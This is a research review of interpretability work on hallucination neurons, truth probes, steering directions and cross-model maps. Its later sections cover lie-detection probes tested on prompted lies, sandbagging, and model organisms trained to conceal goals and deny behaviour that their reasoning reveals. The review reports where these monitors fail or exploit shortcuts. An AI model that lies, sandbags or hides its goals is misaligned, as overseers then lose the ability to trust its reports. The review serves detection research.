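The researchers asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer. The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the contributions of all neurons, with an L1 penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive weights, which were more active in wrong answers, "H-Neurons". These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in the six models, from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families.

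The classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate on new TriviaQA answers, 14 to 20 percentage points better than classifiers built from the same number of random neurons. Without retraining, they were 63% to 72% accurate on NQ-Open and 66% to 76% on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", accuracy ranged from 43% for Llama-3.1-8B to 97% for Llama-3.3-70B. Even a classifier built from random neurons in Mistral-7B was 81% accurate on that test.

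The right and wrong answers in the training data came from different questions, so the classifier could have learned to recognise unfamiliar questions instead of false answers.

To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 (fully suppressed) and 3. They expected the neurons to promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. They measured how often each model

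- accepted a false premise, such as a question about cats' feathers
- followed misleading information in the prompt
- abandoned a right answer when the user said "I don't think that's right"
- complied with harmful requests disguised to get past its safety training

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 raised compliance by roughly 9 and 7 points. There were exceptions, such as Gemma-3-4B, where caving in to the user first became more common and then less common.

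Gao and colleagues don't describe a control in which they scaled random neurons. Compliance rose broadly consistently across models and tests, which is some evidence that the edits did more than disrupt the models, since random edits should sometimes lower compliance. The name "hallucination neurons" might suggest that suppressing them reduces wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, but none of the four tests measures this.

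They then traced the neurons back to pretraining by applying the classifiers, unchanged, to the base models. AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on all three datasets, and above 0.86 for the two Mistral models on TriviaQA. They also ranked all the neurons by how little post-training had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. The H-Neurons' average rank was about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, but the reported lower limit for the Gemma and Llama models is only 0.58, not far from the 0.5 expected of random neurons. The signal therefore exists before post-training, but the scaling experiments used the post-trained versions, so they don't show whether the neurons also promote compliance in base models.

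### A claim that replicated in part

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They used a simpler labeling method, matching the text of each response to the reference answer, and trained a separate classifier on each dataset.

Detection held up. The AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.81 for Gemma and 0.74 for MedGemma. On BioASQ it was above 0.95 for both, and on NQ-Open only 0.63 and 0.61. Cavus and colleagues report that some of their gains exceed the original ones, but they compare AUROC above chance with a gain in accuracy over random neurons, which are different scales. Accuracy makes a fairer comparison. These are percentages for Gemma 3 4B with a classifier trained only on TriviaQA, and the retest figures average the accuracy on right and wrong answers:

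| Test questions | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| BioASQ | 71.0 | 78.1 |
| NQ-Open | 70.7 | 65.3 |

The retest also counted refusals as wrong answers, so its classifiers may partly detect refusals.

The evidence from editing is weaker. Suppressing nine neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The two results differ by one percentage point, or five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%.

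Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons as a group have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. But their significance tests compare suppressing the neurons with no editing, not with suppressing random neurons. Amplifying the neurons lowered accuracy too, which would fit general disruption. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the edits damaged the models' other abilities.

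The selected neurons weren't special. Of the 22 that the classifiers selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that wasn't selected. With an L1 penalty, the choice between such neurons is almost arbitrary. If two neurons have identical contributions, a weight of 1 on either one gives the same penalty as 0.5 on each, so which one is selected depends on tiny chance differences in the data. With a penalty on squared weights, splitting the weight gives a smaller penalty, because 0.5² + 0.5² is only 0.5, compared with 1 for a single neuron. When Cavus and colleagues switched to that penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were still among the highest-ranked.

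They also resampled the training data and repeated the selection. On TriviaQA, the average overlap between two selections (neurons in both, divided by neurons in either) was 0.47, so two lists of ten would share six or seven neurons.

No neuron was selected for all three datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, far more than expected by chance among 348,160 neurons. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The absence of a neuron common to all three is less striking, since the NQ-Open selection had only four neurons and selections varied even within a dataset. The classifier trained on NQ-Open still had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, even though the two selections shared no neurons, so different neurons must carry overlapping information.

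The H-Neurons findings therefore replicated only in part. A small set of neurons again predicted wrong answers, and a paper that reported only the AUROCs could have called this a successful replication. Suppressing the set again changed behaviour, but only slightly and on a different kind of test. The idea that these specific neurons are *the* place where the model represents hallucination did not hold up. The retest covered only one model family and didn't examine over-compliance or base models.

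### Probes that follow a persona

An edit can also fail to change an answer even when the probe's scores track the answer closely. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores for these statements also moved towards "true".

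Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would leave it at 57%. Removing the directions should have undone most of the effect if the persona worked by changing what the model represents as true. A truth probe at the position where the model writes its answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh concludes that the persona works mainly through some other feature at that position, and reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences.

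Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect in at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism. The results cover only linear probes. Another possibility is that the truth directions were involved but the models had other copies of the same information. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, researchers could remove one truth direction and still train another that worked across domains. Ghosh's experiment concerns the effect of a persona, so it doesn't contradict Marks and Tegmark, who changed ordinary true-or-false judgements by *adding* a truth direction.

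*When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared falsehoods that a historical persona would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Probes gave the believed falsehoods higher truth scores than the rejected ones, but still classified them as false overall.

### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

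Marks and Tegmark compared two directions, logistic regression and the difference of means, and found that the second was better for editing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between a probe and the difference of means:

w ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

C is again the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the direction adjusts for that covariance. When λ is very large, C hardly matters and w is the difference of means. When λ is close to 0, the formula is that of Marks and Tegmark's corrected probe.

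In the earlier example with European and non-European statements, geography adds or subtracts 2 from both numbers, so every entry of C is 4. The difference of means is (2, 0), and the formula gives a direction proportional to (4 + λ, −4):

| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0.875 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.75 |

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and a study has too few examples to estimate C well. When λ is close to zero, the probe relies too much on this poor estimate, so a moderate λ gives the best probe.

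Sadeghi and Becker used post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied truthfulness with answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment with Yelp reviews. They compared steering directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction would look better simply because it disturbed the model more.

Probing worked best when λ was about equal to τ, the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the difference of means, AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The best λ was higher for steering than for probing in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

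For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the difference of means' effect on the model's preference for true answers. The reason is mostly geometric. If only movement along the difference of means changes the answer, then

relative effect ≈ relative strength × cosine with the difference of means

The probe directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, and Sadeghi and Becker could apply them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly because of the limit on side effects. A cosine of 0.25 and a relative strength of 1.3 give an effect of 0.33. Much of the intervention goes into cancelling geographic variation, which helps a classifier but has little effect on the answer.

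The size of this gap depends on the prompts. In the main experiment, the steering prompts included an instruction that was missing from the texts used for probing. When the prompts matched, the probe direction in Gemma had 1.3 times the effect of the difference of means, largely because the difference of means had become much weaker. The difference of means therefore isn't always the better choice, although the best steering direction still had a larger λ than the best probe.

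Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards "unknown", using a direction that separates questions the model could sometimes answer correctly from questions it never did. Steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma among errors the model rarely repeated when resampled, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points among errors it nearly always repeated. Confident errors are therefore hard to correct by steering as well as to detect. The direction may partly represent the decision to abstain, since the models had already declined to answer most of the questions in the "unknown" group.

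### Maps between models

To carry directions between models whose hidden states differ in length, Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from model A to model B:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

They fitted M and b to the two models' hidden states for 12,800 neutral texts, made up of 6,400 Wikipedia sentences and the first part of each one. They also fitted a separate map, N, from B back to A. None of the texts had truth labels, so the maps couldn't learn the answers to the later test.

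A steering direction and a probe need different maps. A steering direction is a movement of the hidden state, so it goes forward through M. A probe is a rule for scoring hidden states, so the correct version for B first maps B's hidden state back to A and then applies A's probe:

steering: δ_B = M δ_A  probe: w_B = Nᵀ w_A

Suppose B stores the same two numbers as A, but with the first one doubled. A movement of (1, 0) in A becomes (2, 0) in B. A probe in A that adds the two numbers, (1, 1), must become (0.5, 1) in B to undo the doubling.

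Mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the margin by which the target model's own probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if a model's own probe scores 0.96, a mapped probe that keeps 85% of that margin scores 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.46 = 0.89. Mapped steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own difference-of-means direction, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

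The 12 comparisons come from only three models and two concepts, so they aren't independent. AUROC also can't exceed 1, which makes good probes look more similar than they are. On a scale without that limit, the mapped probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance, and they retained more than steering did in nine comparisons. Nine of the 12 results were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also fitted the TruthfulQA answers and reviews less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

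Inserting mapped hidden states from one model into another has given a similar but more extreme result. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained small neural networks to map hidden states between Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. For a question left out of training, the mapped state was closest to the target model's own state for that question 45% to 50% of the time, with 20 questions to choose from. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted mapped states into the target model as it generated text, and checked whether the output resembled the original question. It did in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question. When Mistral was the target, the output resembled the original question in no trials from either source model.

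These experiments weren't about truth, and the failures are hard to interpret without knowing how often Mistral's own hidden state would have passed the same test. Still, the results show that a map can preserve enough information to identify a question even when the mapped state has no detectable effect on the output.

### What a successful map would prove

A mapped probe that works shows that a linear map can match how two models arrange some information. This is stronger evidence of similarity than two successful refits, because the probe was fitted without labelled examples from the second model.

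Successfully carrying a probe from one model to another doesn't show that the information they share is about truth. Both models process the same sentences, and a model can learn a lot from the wording of a text it didn't write. For instance, right answers in TruthfulQA are often the longest. If a probe in Llama detected long answers, a map fitted to neutral text could easily carry it over to Qwen, where it would again appear to detect truth. Sadeghi and Becker trained and tested their truthfulness directions on TruthfulQA alone, so their results don't rule this out. A better test would be to train the probe on one dataset, map it to another model and test it there on data in which the suspected clue has the opposite relationship to truth, such as negated statements.

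As the persona experiment suggests, a working probe also doesn't show that the second model uses the information. To show that, the mapped direction would have to change the second model's answers about as much as that model's own direction does, and much more than a random direction with the same side effects. Removing the mapped direction should also impair the model's judgements, although a model with several copies of the information could pass the first test and still judge well after the removal.

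Even if a mapped direction passed all of these tests, the two models could compute truth in different ways. One might retrieve a fact directly while the other rules out alternatives, with both storing the result along matching directions for later layers to use. To show a shared mechanism, researchers would also need to trace the steps that produce the signal in each model. A failed transfer may only mean that the map was poor or that the relationship between the models isn't linear.

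## Tests on deliberate false statements

A model that lies has a better answer available, unlike a model that never learned the answer. Tests on lies can therefore separate three things that other tests tend to mix: whether a statement is false, whether the model is unsure, and whether the model disbelieves what it is writing.

Suppose one model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a prompt tells it to lie. A second model never learned the capital, so it guesses. Both answer "Sydney". A signature of falsehood should appear in both models, a signature of uncertainty mainly in the second, and a signature of disbelief only in the first.

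These tests are difficult because researchers have to get the model to lie, and the method they use may leave its own traces in the hidden states.

### Prompted lies in 31 models

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading, and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Later work calls this the Apollo probe, after Apollo Research, which developed it.

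In *Did You Lie?*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the method and found a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold for flagging a response using the scores of single tokens, although the probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens. When they corrected the threshold to flag 1% of harmless responses, the share of lies caught in role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73%. The correction does not change the published AUROCs.

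The same study compared four detectors:

- the Apollo probe
- a "Did-You-Lie" probe, which uses the hidden state where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated follow-up questions
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning as well as its answer

The test used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The researchers then gave the model one of 64 prompts encouraging it to lie or one of 64 others encouraging honesty. They refit the first three detectors, training new versions for every model.

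Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlations with a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The table shows some of the scores for the two probes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies.

| Model | Capability index | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
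|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Larger models are not always more capable, and both probes worked better on the 4B model of Qwen3.5 than on the 32B model of Qwen3. Wu and Wei found the same difference between generations for truth probes. Both probes did worse on Kimi-K2.6, the most capable model, than on Qwen3.5-27B. The two probes' results can also differ on a single model, as they do on Gemma-4-31B. Some of this variation may come from badly placed thresholds rather than a weak signal.

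### Belief or instruction?

A detector can do well on prompted lies just by recognising the instruction to lie. The Apollo probe could have learned to do this, because its training data pair the same true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, so that only the instruction differs between the two classes.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined what deception probes learn in Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The main dataset consists of factual questions, with the model told in the system prompt to give either honest or false answers. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size, too close to the maximum of 1 to show a trend with size.

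Entropy explains almost none of the probes' success. Lying might make a model less certain of its next word, so Kumar used the logit lens to check whether the probes were merely measuring entropy. Entropy's correlation with the probes' scores never exceeded 0.454, and removing the part of the signal that entropy could predict lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

The instruction is a better explanation. According to a summary of Kumar's paper, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told not to. A probe that detected only disbelieved answers couldn't tell these from honest ones, and would get half of those comparisons right by luck. Its AUROC would be about

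- 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.86 if 29% were not lies
- 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.80 if 41% were not lies

The actual scores were far higher, so the probes must have been detecting something that was present even when the model told the truth.

Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, partly because the direction of greatest variation gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80. This result only shows that that direction isn't the best one for this dataset, since a linear probe, which also uses a single direction, scored 0.998.

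von Klinski and colleagues tested for the instruction more directly. They had three models answer questions in character, for instance as a flat-earther, and compared these falsehoods with honest answers given under the default prompt. Then they placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label. A further test set truth against obedience. It asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, for example, and compares "(13)" with "[11]". These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones, for four of the nine probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

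| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The DolusChat probe was trained on pairs of truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompt, which probably explains why it still worked on the second test. Its score on the third suggests that it still does not fully separate truth from following instructions. For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, so its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising. Its success with the characters, which were not in its training data, is better evidence that it tracks what the model would normally say.

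Some probes also detect deception that the model was not instructed to produce. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another model labelled the replies. A probe trained on these replies had an AUROC of 0.98 on new ones and 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.92 on spontaneous deception. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had replied, a probe for spontaneous deception scored only 0.60, so most of the signal arose as the model wrote its reply. The replies included misleading omissions as well as false statements, so this isn't purely a signature of disbelief.

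The same ambiguity affects the trend toward better detection in more capable models. *Did You Lie?* used different prompts to get honest and dishonest answers, so more capable models might simply represent the instruction more clearly. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the DolusChat dataset. Detectors still worked better on larger models, in tests of Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation. But DolusChat's deceptive replies contradict information in the prompt, and larger models may just be better at identifying contradictions.

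### New styles and new kinds of lie

Kumar's probes did worse when the models had to answer in an unusual style, such as that of a pirate or Shakespeare. Over eight styles, the average AUROC was 0.76 for the 4B model and 0.49 for the 27B one. This gap came from the probes' narrow training data, not from model size. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the averages on the other four were 0.979 and 0.983.

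A test posted on the forum LessWrong varied the kind of lie instead. It used three of the datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested, covering role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters processed responses written by Llama 3.3 70B. AUROC averaged between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model, on held-out responses from the training dataset. It averaged 0.468 over the 30 tests on a different dataset.

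That average is close to chance, but it includes some strongly reversed results. Probes trained on role-playing scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52.

On the role-playing dataset, AUROC rose from 0.86 for the 1B Llama to 0.91 for the 3B and 0.94 for the 8B. A different model had written the responses, so none of these models was lying. A lie detector can therefore improve with model size merely because larger models process the text better.

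*A deception probe result changed when I averaged different*, a follow-up by the same author, shows that the reversal depends on which tokens are averaged. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.22 with hidden states averaged over the whole response and 0.58 with only the last four tokens. The follow-up also found that knowing only which question set an item in the sandbagging data came from was enough for an AUROC of 0.946. This shortcut could explain why probes trained on that dataset scored at least 0.99 on it, even in the 1B model.

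Training the model itself to report its lies had a similar limit. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 models from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

### Checking what a model believes

A lie detector for safety work would need to catch lies that a model learned to tell in training and tells without being instructed to. Researchers study such lies by building model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw.

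A model trained to make a false statement isn't necessarily lying when it makes it. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may still believe that the sky is blue, which would make the statement a lie. But it may also have come to believe the new claim, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. A detector that doesn't flag the statement is wrong in the first case and right in the other two. A detector that does flag it may be responding to an effect of the training rather than to a lie.

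*Did You Lie?* surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. The developers of some families had checked only the models' behaviour. One model, trained to believe that the user is female, assumed a male user on 23% of new tasks.

Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose self-reports are unreliable. Before any such training, it gave false admissions of hidden goals or deliberate underperformance on 17% to 27% of questions, depending on the question set. Labels for prompted lies can be unreliable too. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, about a quarter changed.

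The AI Security Institute team trained 13 model organisms from Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B to get more reliable labels. Some invent citations on AI safety questions, some secretly assume the user's gender, and some do badly at maths when the question is in English. All of them mention the behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. The team discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

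The training text had included such reasoning, so the models could have learned to recite it. The researchers therefore gave some of them new tasks that involve the belief indirectly, such as translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of cases when based on Qwen3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

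The researchers acknowledge that this procedure is partly circular. Showing that a model disbelieves its own statement is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect.

### Lies instilled by training

On the 13 organisms, the three detectors that don't use written reasoning did much worse than on prompted lies. These are the medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
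|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The judge that reads the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were evident from the reasoning. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but it had the same AUROC as the Did-You-Lie probe and scored the lie above the honest response in three quarters of pairs. Much of its low balanced accuracy therefore comes from its threshold, which was set on ordinary chat responses.

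The drop could come from training or from what the organisms lie about, which also differs. As a control, the researchers prompted untrained Qwen3.5-27B to show the gender behaviour. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie with or without training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline. However, Jayabahu found little difference between trained and instructed deception once behaviour matched.

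Better probes recover much of the loss. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) retested seven of the organisms and added one of their own. Their main probe uses activations from many tokens and six layers, and was trained on data from a collection of 163,016 conversations. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths one. The new probes differ from the earlier ones in both architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

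Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it out of context. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but failures are hard to count when a missed lie can be reclassified as a sincere statement.

A simpler measure did just as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight organisms, against 0.908 for the probe. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. The lie was therefore detectable from the model's output probabilities as well as from its hidden states.
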